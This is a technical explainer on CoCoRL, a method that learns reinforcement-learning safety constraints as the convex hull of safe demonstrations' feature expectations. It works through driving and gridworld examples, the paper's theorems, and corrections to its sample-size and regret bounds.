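# CoCoRL: learning safety constraints from demonstrations with unknown rewards

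## Inferring shared safety rules when goals are unknown

Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL) is a method for inferring safety rules from examples of safe behaviour. Reinforcement learning trains an agent (a program that acts in some environment) to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can, but the reward alone rarely covers everything the designers care about. In driving, for example, people have different destinations and different styles, depending on whether they are late for work or have a child asleep in the back. They all keep to roughly the same rules about speed, distance and lanes. Someone who only watches the cars doesn't know the drivers' destinations or the rules. CoCoRL uses such observations to infer a set of limits within which an agent can pursue a new goal, such as driving to an address that none of the observed drivers went to.

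The method comes from *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, by David Lindner, Xin Chen, Sebastian Tschiatschek, Katja Hofmann and Andreas Krause. They posted the paper on 25 May 2023, revised it in March 2024 and presented it that May at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics.

Four of the five CoCoRL researchers had already worked on a related problem. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) studied a learner with a known goal and an unknown constraint. In a linear bandit, a learner repeatedly picks one option $x$ from a fixed list and gets back a noisy number that depends linearly on a description of the option. Here, the learner knew the reward $\theta^T x$ of every option in advance, and each pick gave one noisy reading of the constraint value $\phi^T x$. It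 had to find the best option that satisfied the constraint, using as few readings as possible. For example, a car maker can compute a controller's travel time directly but has to ask drivers and passengers whether the ride feels safe.

The 2022 paper also shows why one might express rules as constraints instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward. In its example, a car should hold a target speed while mostly staying in lane and away from other cars. When the task changes to pulling over to the side of the road, the old penalty is so strong that the penalised car never does it. When the task stays the same but three vehicles block the road, the penalised car tries to drive through them because it is still rewarded for speed. The constrained car pulls over in the first case and stops in the second, with no retuning. CoCoRL also uses constraints, but its learner has much less information,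 since it doesn't know what the drivers want and can't query the constraint's value.

### Policies, costs and feature expectations

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Following it produces a trajectory, a sequence of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$. If each step brings a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, the policy's discounted return is

$$G_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

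where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, and the expectation averages over whatever chance there is in the policy and the environment.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds costs. Each cost function $c_j$ has its own expected discounted total and its own threshold $\xi_j$:

$$J_j(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, c_j(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le \xi_j,\qquad j=1,\dots,n.$$

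The agent maximises return among the policies that meet all $n$ conditions. Those policies make up the true safe set.

Feature expectations are the last ingredient, and they go back to Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A feature map $f(s,a)$ records $d$ chosen measurements at each step. For a car these might be whether it has just hit something or whether it is in the middle lane. The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted totals of those measurements,

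$$f(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t f(s_t,a_t)\Big]\in\mathbb{R}^d,$$

so that a whole policy, however complicated, becomes one point in a $d$-dimensional space.

In a toy example, trips last three steps and $\gamma=0.9$, so the steps have weights 1, 0.9 and 0.81. There are two features, speeding and following too closely, each 1 when it happens and 0 otherwise. The hidden rule is that the expected weighted total of speeding plus twice that of close following must not exceed 2. A driver in a hurry gets a reward of 2 per step, and 3 when speeding.

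| Policy | Behaviour | $f(\pi)$ | Expected cost | Return for the hurried driver | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | speeds at the first two steps | (1.90, 0) | 1.90 | 7.32 | yes |
| B | follows too closely at the last step | (0, 0.81) | 1.62 | 5.42 | yes |
| C | speeds throughout | (2.71, 0) | 2.71 | 8.13 | no |
| D | does neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 5.42 | yes |

The hurried driver would like C and has to settle for A.

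A CMDP limits expected cost, which is an average over many trips, so a policy that counts as safe can still have an occasional bad event. If a driver tosses a fair coin before each trip and drives like C on heads and like D on tails, the expected cost is 1.355, under the limit of 2, although half the trips cost 2.71. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives a more extreme example with a budget of 25. Ninety episodes at cost 0 and ten at cost 100 average 10, which is within budget, but one episode in ten costs four times the limit.

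They found the same gap in trained agents. On a navigation task from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, an algorithm called CPO had a mean cost of 19 over three training runs, below the budget of 25, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. The other four algorithms they tried on that task exceeded the budget even on average, so the high costs in their worst episodes are less surprising. Any safety guarantee from CoCoRL also applies only to average cost.

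A designer can forbid violations entirely by using a hard constraint. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a constraint hard when its threshold equals the lowest cost any trajectory can have, usually zero. If costs can't be negative, an expected total of zero means that violations have zero probability. Any looser constraint is soft, and discounting softens it further. At $\gamma=0.9$, a violation at step 50 counts for about half a percent of what it would have counted at the start.

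### What the learner has and what it lacks

The learner starts with $k$ demonstrations, each of which is a safe policy or, more realistically, a batch of trajectories sampled from one. It also has the feature map $f$ and an environment, such as a simulator, where it can try out policies. It doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, which are the chances that an action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

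It doesn't know the reward functions behind the demonstrations, and these may all be different. Nor does it know the cost functions, the thresholds, or even how many constraints there are. What it may assume is that each cost is a weighted sum of the features,

$$c_j(s,a)=\phi_j^T f(s,a),$$

with weights $\phi_j$ that it never sees. Someone then hands it an evaluation reward $r_{\text{eval}}$, the new goal, and it should come up with a policy that has a high return $G_{r_{\text{eval}}}(\pi)$ and still satisfies $J_j(\pi)\le\xi_j$ for every $j$.

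How restrictive the linearity assumption is depends on the features. If every state-action pair has its own indicator feature, any cost function can be written as a weighted sum of the features, but the feature space then has as many dimensions as there are pairs. The assumption is more restrictive with a few hand-picked features. For example, if the features record speeding and rain separately, no choice of weights can express a rule against speeding in the rain, because the rule concerns the combination. The designer would have to think to add "speeding while it rains" as a separate feature.

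Two existing lines of research address similar problems. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers constraints that explain the demonstrated behaviour, usually with the reward known. For instance, Papadopoulos and Vouros assume observable rewards in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*.

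As Liu and colleagues explain, many different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, and fixing the reward rules some of them out. In their small gridworld example, the agent's task is to find the shortest path to a goal, but the expert takes a detour. Since the direct route would have been better for the expert, the learner infers that something on it must be off limits. It marks the region as forbidden, plans again, and repeats until its own path matches the expert's.

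When the reward is unknown, what an expert avoids is only weak evidence of a prohibition, because the expert may simply have preferred something else. In the toy example, a learner who sees only policy B can't tell whether its driver stays under the speed limit because of a rule or because there was no hurry. In fact, the driver had some room to speed. But if the demonstrations are safe, the behaviour in them is permitted whatever the motive, and this is the only evidence CoCoRL uses. By itself, it would only allow the learner to copy the demonstrations exactly, which would be useless for a new goal. To go further, the learner needs to know something about the shape of the true safe set.

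### Why a mixture of safe policies is safe

Take two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ and a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Abbeel and Ng mix them by tossing a biased coin once, at the start of a trajectory. With probability $\lambda$ the agent follows $\pi_1$ all the way to the end, and otherwise it follows $\pi_2$. Expectations are linear, so the feature expectations of the mixture $\pi_\lambda$ are simply the weighted average:

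$$f(\pi_\lambda)=\lambda f(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)f(\pi_2).$$

Flipping the coin once per trip gives the average of the two policies' features. Flipping it before every action creates a third policy, whose features can differ from that average. Suppose a driver reaches a dangerous crossing only by turning left at two junctions in a row, and going straight at the first one leads to the motorway. One policy always turns left and the other never does. A fair coin flipped before each trip brings the car to the crossing on half of all trips, which is the average of the two policies. A fair coin flipped at every junction brings it there on a quarter of them.

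An agent that draws lots before setting off may seem an odd thing to deploy, but in a finite environment it doesn't have to work that way. The occupancy measure $\omega_\pi(s,a)$ of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state. Both *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describe the set of all achievable occupancy measures as a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid with no dents, so the average of two of them is again achievable. The latter paper also gives the formula for turning an occupancy measure back into an ordinary policy:

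$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\omega(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\omega(s,a')}.$$

The resulting policy turns left half the time at the first junction and always at the second, because only the left-turning driver reaches the second. It reaches the crossing on half of all trips, as with the coin toss. Feature expectations are weighted sums of occupancies, so this single policy has exactly the same feature expectations as the mixture.

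Now the lemma, which is Lemma 1 in Lindner and colleagues' CoCoRL paper: the true safe set is convex in feature space, meaning that the straight line between any two safe points consists of safe points. Because the costs are linear in the features, $J_j(\pi)=\phi_j^T f(\pi)$. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are both safe, then for every constraint $j$

$$\begin{aligned}J_j(\pi_\lambda)&=\phi_j^T\big(\lambda f(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)f(\pi_2)\big)=\lambda J_j(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)J_j(\pi_2)\\&\le\lambda\xi_j+(1-\lambda)\xi_j=\xi_j.\end{aligned}$$

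In the toy example, an even mixture of A and B has feature expectations (0.95, 0.405) and expected cost $0.95+2\times0.405=1.76$, halfway between 1.90 and 1.62. Geometrically, each constraint keeps the part of feature space on one side of a flat boundary, so the region that satisfies all of them is convex.

The argument depends heavily on the constraints being on expected costs. A chance constraint instead requires the total cost of a trajectory to stay below a limit $d$ with high probability, $\mathbb{P}_\pi(\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\le d)\ge 1-\delta$. This rules out many policies that are acceptable on average but terrible one time in ten. But Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, point out that such a constraint depends on the full distribution of trajectories, which breaks the linear structure and generally makes the feasible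 set nonconvex.

An even more basic obstacle is that a learner that works with feature expectations can't distinguish some safe policies from unsafe ones. Suppose one policy has a cost of 10 on every trip, while another has a cost of 100 on every tenth trip and zero otherwise. If cost is the only feature, both policies have the same feature expectations, so the learner can't separate them. Yet a rule that at most 5% of trips may have a cost above 25 allows the first and forbids the second. The designer could add features that identify high-cost trips, but would then have to know in advance roughly what the rule is about. Defining safety by average cost is therefore a weakness of the CMDP, though it also makes the two-line proof possible.

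The proof doesn't use the drivers' rewards, and the learner can apply the result without knowing the weights, the thresholds or the number of constraints. If it knows only that A and B are safe, it can conclude that every policy whose feature expectations lie on the line between them is safe too. With more demonstrations, the line becomes a region, the convex hull of the demonstrated points, and an agent with a new goal can look for its best policy anywhere inside it.

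## How CoCoRL turns demonstrations into a safe set

CoCoRL estimates the feature expectations of each demonstration and computes the convex hull of those points. The inferred safe set is the set of policies whose feature expectations lie in the hull. CoCoRL then gives an ordinary constrained reinforcement learning algorithm the evaluation reward and the faces of the hull as constraints.

For example, three drivers can be described by two features, the share of time each spends speeding, $x$, and the share each spends tailgating, $y$. These are discounted shares, meaning feature expectations multiplied by $1-\gamma$ so that they run from 0 to 1. The hidden rules limit each share to 0.2. The first driver speeds a fifth of the time and never tailgates, at (0.2, 0). The second tailgates a fifth of the time and never speeds, at (0, 0.2). The third does a little of both, at (0.05, 0.05). The learner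 receives all three as safe demonstrations but isn't given the limits.

### Building the hull

When the learner has only $N$ trajectories from each policy, it estimates the policy's feature expectations by averaging the trajectories' discounted feature totals. This estimate is unbiased but noisy. The end of this section explains how the noise affects safety. Until then, we treat the estimates as exact.

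To find the hull, Lindner and colleagues use Quickhull, a standard algorithm from the 1990s. In two dimensions, Quickhull draws a line between the leftmost and rightmost points and looks for the point furthest from the line on each side. Each of these forms a triangle with the line, and the algorithm discards everything inside the triangles. It then repeats the search from the new edges until no points are left outside. In more dimensions, flat faces take the place of edges. (Quickhull gets slow when there are many dimensions, and later methods replace it.) The output is a list of linear inequalities, one per face. For the three drivers these are

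$$x+y\le 0.2,\qquad x+3y\ge 0.2,\qquad 3x+y\ge 0.2.$$

The implementation selects demonstrations for Quickhull one at a time, starting with a random one. At each step, it solves a small quadratic program to measure how far each remaining demonstration is from the current hull, then adds the furthest. It stops when the furthest remaining one is closer than a chosen distance. Without this procedure, a cluster of nearly identical demonstrations would produce many tiny faces, which cause numerical problems and give the solver more constraints. Lindner (2023) notes in his doctoral dissertation, *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that CoCoRL keeps its guarantees if the stopping distance is small enough. Any stopping distance preserves safety, because leaving out demonstrations can't enlarge the hull, but stopping too early can reduce the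 agent's return.

Quickhull also fails on degenerate inputs, where the points lie in a space with fewer dimensions than there are features. This happens easily, for example when no driver ever leaves the road and the feature for driving off the road is zero in every demonstration. In such cases, the implementation uses a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the demonstrations vary, and builds the hull in those directions only. When it translates the faces back to the full space, it adds constraints that hold the remaining directions at their demonstrated values, up to a small numerical tolerance that lets the agent go slightly outside the hull. With only one or two demonstrations, the hull is a point or a line segment, and the code writes its inequalities directly.

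### Why the agent stays safe

Theorem 1 in the CoCoRL paper states that every policy in the inferred safe set is safe under the true constraints. It extends the convexity lemma from two policies to any number. If $f(\pi)$ is in the hull, it is a weighted average $\sum_i\lambda_i f(\pi_i)$ of the demonstrated points, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The policy's cost under each true constraint is the same weighted average of the demonstrations' costs. None of those costs exceeds the threshold, so their average doesn't either.

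The demonstrators don't have to be good at anything except staying safe, so they could be driving aimlessly. But the proof holds only if every one of them is safe. If a fourth driver sped 40% of the time, at (0.4, 0), the hull would grow to include (0.3, 0.05), which is well over the speeding limit.

The agent still needs a way to search the hull, and Theorem 2 provides it. The convex hull of finitely many points is the set of solutions of finitely many linear inequalities, $Ax\le b$. Let $A_j$ be the $j$-th row of $A$, and define a new cost function with its own threshold for each row:

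$$\hat c_j(s,a)=A_j f(s,a),\qquad \hat\xi_j=b_j.$$

The expected discounted total of $\hat c_j$ is $A_j f(\pi)$, so a policy satisfies all the new constraints exactly when its feature expectations are in the hull. These constraints and the evaluation reward form the inferred CMDP, whose solution is the best policy in the inferred safe set. If that set contains a policy that is optimal under the true constraints, the agent will find it or an equally good one.

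The inferred constraints can differ from the true ones. The drivers obey two rules, but the inferred CMDP has three constraints, one for each face of the hull. Two of these have negative costs. For example, $x+3y\ge 0.2$ becomes $-x-3y\le -0.2$ when written as an upper limit. For small problems with known dynamics, linear programming solves the inferred CMDP exactly. For larger problems, the agent can use any constrained reinforcement learning algorithm, but Theorem 1 does not apply if training ends at a policy slightly outside the hull.

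Here is how four candidate policies fare in the example:

| Policy $(x,y)$ | $x+y$ (at most 0.2) | $x+3y$ (at least 0.2) | $3x+y$ (at least 0.2) | In the hull? | Truly safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.08) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.38 | yes | yes |
| (0.15, 0.15) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | no | yes |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | yes |
| (0.25, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | no | no |

The agent could reach (0.1, 0.08) by picking one of the three drivers at random before each trip, with probabilities 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and copying that driver. Any other policy with the same two shares is just as acceptable, even if it drives somewhere else.

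CoCoRL correctly rejects (0.25, 0), but it also rejects two safe policies, one of which never breaks any rule. The true safe set is a square with sides of 0.2, and the hull covers only a quarter of it.

### Why the hull can't be larger

Without further assumptions, the learner can't guarantee that a policy outside the hull is safe, so it rejects even a driver who never speeds and never tailgates, though that seems absurd. Corollary 1 states that for any policy outside the hull, some constraints and rewards make every demonstration safe and optimal but that policy unsafe. The proof takes the faces of the hull as the true constraints, which all the demonstrations satisfy and the policy doesn't. If the reward is the same everywhere, every safe policy is optimal, including the demonstrations.

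One such rule would exclude (0.15, 0.15) by limiting speeding and tailgating *together* to a fifth of the time. The three drivers behave exactly as they would under that rule. To exclude (0, 0), the rule would have to be something like $3x+y\ge 0.2$, which requires people to speed or tailgate sometimes. Nobody would write that rule, but the learner can't dismiss it because it has only two columns of numbers and doesn't know what they measure. If $x$ were the share of time spent above 60 km/h on a motorway, a lower limit would make sense.

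A designer often knows whether each feature raises or lowers the cost. Suppose no cost weight is negative, so that more of a feature never makes a policy safer. Then any policy that speeds no more and tailgates no more than some point in the hull must be safe. In the example, this removes the hull's two lower faces and leaves only $x+y\le 0.2$. The faultless driver is now accepted, and the accepted region doubles to half of the square. The policy at (0.15, 0.15) is still rejected, because the true constraint could still be the combined limit. CoCoRL doesn't make this assumption about the weights, so a designer would have to add it.

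In an appendix, Lindner and colleagues also derive a region of policies that are provably unsafe, assuming the demonstrations are exactly optimal. A policy that is optimal for a linear reward lies on the boundary of the true safe set, unless every policy earns the same reward. So if counting a new policy as safe would put a demonstration strictly inside the safe set, the new policy must be unsafe.

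This inference is much riskier than using the hull. If (0, 0) were safe, (0.05, 0.05) would lie strictly inside the triangle between (0, 0), (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2), so the argument concludes that (0, 0) is unsafe. That conclusion is false, because the driver at (0.05, 0.05) was a bit careless and wasn't optimal for any such reward. The hull gives no wrong answers here, since Theorem 1 only requires the driver to be safe.

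### When the features miss the rule

The argument so far assumes that the costs are linear in the features. If the features are poorly chosen, the hull can contain unsafe policies. Suppose that the only feature is the car's average sideways position while it passes an obstacle, from 0 at the left edge of the road to 1 at the right edge. The obstacle stands in the middle, at 0.5. One demonstrator passes it on the left, at 0.2, and another on the right, at 0.8. The hull is the interval from 0.2 to 0.8, so it includes a policy that drives straight into the obstacle, which has a feature expectation of 0.5.

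The convexity lemma still holds here, because tossing a coin between left and right is safe. That policy has an average position of 0.5, but the learner accepts *every* policy with that average, including one that drives down the middle and hits the obstacle. A cost that is high in the middle and low on both sides can't be written as a weighted sum of the position. Adding a feature that records whether the car is within a metre of the obstacle would solve the problem. This feature is 0 for both demonstrators and therefore 0 throughout the hull, so the learner rejects the policy that collides.

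More demonstrations don't help with this kind of mistake. If position is the only feature, demonstrations from a thousand careful drivers would produce the same interval or a wider one.

### Using the constraints for a new goal

The evaluation reward doesn't appear anywhere in the proof of Theorem 1, so the learned constraints are safe to use with any goal. Whether they are *useful* with a new goal is less obvious. Suppose that the dynamics haven't changed and the new reward is a weighted sum of the same features, $r_{\text{eval}}(s,a)=\theta^T f(s,a)$. Then for any policy in the hull,

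$$G_{r_{\text{eval}}}(\pi)=\theta^T f(\pi)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\theta^T f(\pi_i)\le\max_i\,\theta^T f(\pi_i).$$

No policy in the inferred safe set scores higher under a new reward than the best demonstration. The learner could therefore skip the hull and the constrained solver, score each demonstration, and copy the best one. If the new reward is $3x+2y$, for example, the three drivers score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.25, and nothing in the triangle scores above 0.6. Lindner and colleagues note this in an appendix.

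When each state-action pair has its own indicator feature, every reward is a weighted sum of the features. So in a gridworld with such features, CoCoRL can do no better than the best demonstration as long as the dynamics stay the same, even if the goals move. It may still help in practice if the learner has only trajectories and no policy to copy, because solving the inferred CMDP produces a policy.

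To do better than the best demonstration under the same dynamics, the agent needs a reward that depends on something outside the hull's features. For example, if the designer included a feature for arriving at each address, an address that no demonstrator visited would have value zero throughout the hull, and the agent could never go there. If the hull covers only speeding and tailgating, the agent can take any route to any address as long as its shares of speeding and tailgating are acceptable. Two policies at the same point in the hull can then have very different returns, and there may be no demonstration worth copying. CoCoRL's driving experiments build the hull on only four features, which leaves room for this kind of gain.

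Features can be left out only if no rule depends on them. For example, CoCoRL can't learn a rule against driving past a school if location isn't among the hull's features, however carefully the demonstrators avoid the school.

### Using the constraints in a new environment

The transition probabilities don't appear in the safety proof either. The hull of the demonstrations lies inside the region where $\phi_j^T x\le\xi_j$ for every $j$, so if a policy's feature expectations in another environment fall in the hull, its costs there are also within the thresholds. This requires the features, cost weights, thresholds and discount factor to stay the same. The discount factor matters because a car that speeds all the time accumulates a discounted total of 10 at $\gamma=0.9$ but 100 at $\gamma=0.99$, so a limit learned at one value doesn't carry over to the other.

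In the original environment, the agent can always reach the hull by mixing the demonstrations, but in a new one there may be no policy whose feature expectations lie in the hull. Suppose the agent from the example moves to an empty road, where tailgating is impossible and $y=0$. The faces then require both $x\le 0.2$ and $x\ge 0.2$, so the agent has to speed exactly a fifth of the time. If a limiter also prevents its car from speeding, the inferred CMDP has no solution, even though driving down the road would be safe. Knowing that the costs only rise with the features would solve both problems.

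New dynamics can also make the hull more useful. If the agent can no longer reach any of the demonstrated points, it can't copy a demonstration, but it may still find a good policy elsewhere in the hull.

### Sampling error

With estimated feature expectations, the hull is slightly in the wrong place. The danger comes from demonstrations that look more reckless in the sample than they really are, because they push the hull out past the true limits. Theorem 5 is meant to control this. It concerns the number of trajectories per policy that ensures, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that policies in the estimated hull exceed no threshold by more than $\varepsilon$. The printed answer is

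$$N>\frac{d\,\log(nk/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)}$$

for $d$ features, $n$ constraints and $k$ demonstrations. The supporting lemma contains a mistake, which Lindner repeats in the dissertation.

The strategy of the proof is sound. The estimated cost of a demonstration is an average over $N$ independent trips. If each step costs between 0 and 1, each trip costs between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so replacing one trip changes the average by at most $1/(N(1-\gamma))$. McDiarmid's inequality limits the chance that such an average is too high by $\varepsilon$ or more, and for this it uses the sum of the *squares* of those maximum changes:

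$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\varepsilon^2}{N\cdot\frac{1}{N^2(1-\gamma)^2}}\right)=\exp\!\big(-2\varepsilon^2N(1-\gamma)^2\big).$$

There are $nk$ combinations of a constraint and a demonstration, so the chance that any of the estimates is that far off is at most $nk$ times this. If none is, then every point in the estimated hull, as an average of estimated demonstrations, is at most $\varepsilon$ over each threshold. The published proof leaves out the squares. With them, the requirement becomes

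$$N\ge\frac{\log(nk/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the largest possible cost of a trajectory is 10, so $\varepsilon=0.1$ is 1% of the range. For these values, 4 constraints, 200 demonstrations and $\delta=0.05$, the corrected formula gives about 48,400 trajectories per policy, or nearly ten million in total. The printed formula gives about 4,840 times the number of features, which is too low for fewer than ten features and higher than necessary for more than ten.

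The difference can matter. With four features, the printed formula gives about 19,400 trajectories. If each trajectory has a cost of 0 or 10 with equal probability, and all 200 demonstrations have an expected cost exactly at the limit of 5, then the chance that at least one estimated cost exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 is roughly 40% at that sample size, not the stated 5%.

The learner doesn't know $n$, but a rough guess is enough because $n$ is inside the logarithm. Going from 4 constraints to 8 adds only about 3,500 trajectories per policy. The $(1-\gamma)^2$ factor matters much more, since raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the requirement by a hundred for the same $\varepsilon$. These are worst-case numbers, and policies whose trips all have about the same cost need far fewer. Still, it's hard to imagine anyone collecting tens of thousands of trips from one human driver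 whose habits never change.

A stricter alternative removes the $\varepsilon$ allowance. The learner puts a confidence set, such as a box, around each estimated point so that the set contains the true point with high probability. It then keeps only the policies that are in the hull for every choice of one point from each set. These policies form the guaranteed hull. If every confidence set contains its true point, every policy in the guaranteed hull is exactly safe.

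The guaranteed hull can easily be empty. In the example, if each share is uncertain by 0.04 either way, the point at (0.05, 0.05) could lie on either side of the line between the other two, and no policy is in every possible hull. The guaranteed hull also takes a lot of computation to find when there are many features, because the learner has to intersect many ordinary hulls.

Lindner expects the guaranteed hull to be too conservative, especially when there is only one trajectory per policy, and suggests extra assumptions for that case, such as a deterministic environment or demonstrations in which every trajectory is safe. If every trajectory is safe, the learner can treat each one as a separate demonstration without estimating an average, and Theorem 1 applies directly to the hull of the observed trajectories.

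## How many demonstrations it needs and how it performed in simulation

One safe demonstration is enough for safety, because the agent can simply copy it. More demonstrations enlarge the hull and so give the agent more room to pursue its new goal. Lindner and colleagues measure what the agent still misses as regret. For a reward $r$, this is

$$\mathcal{R}=G_r(\pi_{\text{true}})-G_r(\pi_{\text{hull}}),$$

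where $\pi_{\text{true}}$ is the truly safe policy with the highest return and $\pi_{\text{hull}}$ is the best policy in the inferred safe set. With the three drivers and the reward $3x+2y$, the best point in the true square is (0.2, 0.2), which is worth 1.0. The best point in the triangle is worth 0.6, so the regret is 0.4.

### Optimal demonstrators

Theorem 3 gives a number of demonstrations after which the regret is probably zero. It assumes that every demonstrator gets the highest return possible within the true constraints, that rewards are weighted sums of the features, and that the new goal comes from the same distribution as the demonstrators' goals.

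A linear reward reaches its maximum over a flat-sided region at a corner, so (ties aside) each optimal demonstrator reveals one corner of the true safe set. If a demonstrator has already revealed the corner that is best for the new goal, the hull contains it and the regret is zero. Let $P(v)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn reward has its best point at corner $v$. All $k$ demonstrators miss that corner with probability $(1-P(v))^k$, and the new goal needs it with probability $P(v)$, so

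$$\mathbb{P}(\mathcal{R}>0)\le\sum_v P(v)\,(1-P(v))^k.$$

It helps that the corners demonstrators rarely reveal are also the ones a new goal rarely needs. To get a sample size, Lindner and colleagues make each term of the sum at most $\delta/f_v$, where $f_v$ is an upper bound on the number of corners. This holds when

$$k\ge\frac{\log(\delta/f_v)}{\log(1-\delta/f_v)}.$$

For example, four non-negative features with one upper limit each form a four-dimensional box with 16 corners, if every combination is achievable. The formula then gives about 810 demonstrations at $\delta=0.1$.

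That is far more than necessary. No term of the sum can exceed $1/(ek)$, whatever $P(v)$ is, so $k\ge f_v/(e\delta)$ is enough. For the same box, that means 59 demonstrations. If all 16 corners are equally likely, 36 are enough.

The number of corners is a bigger problem. Lindner and colleagues bound it in terms of the number of constraints $n$ and features $d$, and say it is typically on the order of $n^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$. But the environment adds corners too. The speeding and tailgating limits meet at one corner of the square, and the other three exist because nobody can speed or tailgate a negative share of the time. In a gridworld where every cell-action pair has its own feature, each deterministic policy can be a corner before the constraints cut any off. A 3×3 grid with five actions has up to $5^9$ such policies, nearly two million. Sample sizes based on such counts are too large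 to be useful in practice, but the expected regret still goes to zero as $k$ grows.

The regret goes to zero only for goals like the demonstrators'. For a different kind of goal, the best corner may be one that no demonstrator has a reason to visit, and the regret can then stay positive no matter how many demonstrations there are. The agent remains safe in both cases.

### Noisy demonstrators

People are not optimal, so Theorem 4 replaces the perfect demonstrators with Boltzmann-rational ones, who choose policies at random but favour those with higher returns. The density of their choices is proportional to $\exp(\beta G_{r_i}(\pi))$ over the truly safe policies and zero elsewhere. At $\beta=0$ a demonstrator chooses uniformly among the safe policies, and as $\beta$ grows the choice gets closer to optimal. The noise affects only how well demonstrators pursue their goals, so they never break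 a safety constraint by mistake. This is an odd assumption to make about imperfect people, but Theorem 1 depends on it.

The stated requirement is

$$k\ge\frac{\log(\delta/f_v)}{\log\!\big(1-\exp(-\beta d/(1-\gamma))\big)}.$$

For the 16 corners, with $\delta=0.1$, $\beta=1$, $d=4$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this comes to about $10^{18}$ demonstrations. At $\beta=2$ it rises to about $3\times10^{35}$, even though these demonstrators are more rational. This is because the proof uses a lower bound on the probability of any safe policy under any reward, and a more rational demonstrator is less likely to choose a policy that is bad for their own goal.

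The lower bound is also wrong. It puts the probability of every safe policy at $\exp(-\beta d/(1-\gamma))$ or more, so at $\beta=0$ each one has a probability of at least 1. The proof treats a probability density as the chance of hitting a corner exactly. When the policies form a continuum, that chance is zero, so after any finite number of demonstrations the hull normally stays a little short of the corner and the regret stays above zero. For a finite list of $M$ policies, dividing the lower bound by $M$ repairs the argument but requires about $M$ times as many demonstrations.

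When the policies form a continuum, only the claim about the limit is plausible. The density is positive at every safe policy, so with enough demonstrations, some should land arbitrarily close to each corner, but this can take a very large number. If blind demonstrators were spread evenly over the four-dimensional box, only one in 10,000 would fall within a tenth of the box's width of a given corner in every direction.

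### Tests without dynamics

The simplest experiments have a single state. Each action is a point in $d$-dimensional space and is its own feature vector, so the only thing to learn is the shape of the safe region. Lindner and colleagues drew rewards and constraint directions at random from the unit sphere, set every threshold to 1, and used 8, 12 or 16 constraints with 100 random seeds.

CoCoRL never returned an unsafe solution. It needed more demonstrations in higher dimensions, but the number of constraints made no noticeable difference. This is better than the worst case, since extra constraints can create many more corners. In four dimensions, a solid with 8 faces has at most 20 corners, while one with 16 faces can have 104. Presumably random constraints rarely produce so many corners, or random rewards mostly lead to the same few.

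### Gridworlds

In the gridworlds, an agent can move left, right, up or down or stay put. It collects reward in goal cells, and constraints restrict how often it may visit certain cells, called limited cells. Lindner and colleagues used 3×3 grids with two goal cells, three limited cells and two constraints, and ran 100 random seeds. Rewards average 1 in goal cells and 0 elsewhere, and each demonstrator's rewards vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the demonstrators' goals differ only slightly.

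The experiments use three settings. In the first, the new goal resembles the demonstrators' goals and the grid is the same. In the second, task transfer, the experimenters draw a new set of goal cells. With two goals among nine cells, the new pair shares no cell with the old one in about 58% of random draws. In the third, environment transfer, the demonstrators' moves always succeed, but the agent acts in a grid where a random action replaces the intended one with probability 0.2.

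Nobody had a ready-made competitor for learning constraints with unknown rewards, so Lindner and colleagues built three from IRL:

- Average IRL infers a separate reward for each demonstration, averages them and adds the average to the evaluation reward. The hope is that the individual goals wash out and the shared avoidance remains.
- Shared Reward IRL splits each inferred reward into a personal part and a penalty common to all demonstrators, and learns both at once.
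- Known Reward IRL is given the demonstrators' true rewards and learns only the common penalty. It therefore has information that CoCoRL does without.

The main versions use maximum entropy IRL. The algorithm finds a policy for its current reward estimate and compares that policy's feature expectations with a demonstrator's. It raises the weights of features whose expectations are higher for the demonstrator and lowers the others. After cycling through the demonstrators this way, it adds the learned penalty to the evaluation reward.

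CoCoRL produced safe policies in all three settings, while the IRL methods did not and generally had lower returns. CoCoRL's return approached that of the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. In the setting without transfer, Known Reward IRL had a high return but was unsafe. The other two IRL methods began unsafe and later became safe, but their returns fell. Replacing maximum entropy IRL with maximum margin IRL, an older variant, gave slightly better returns but worse safety.

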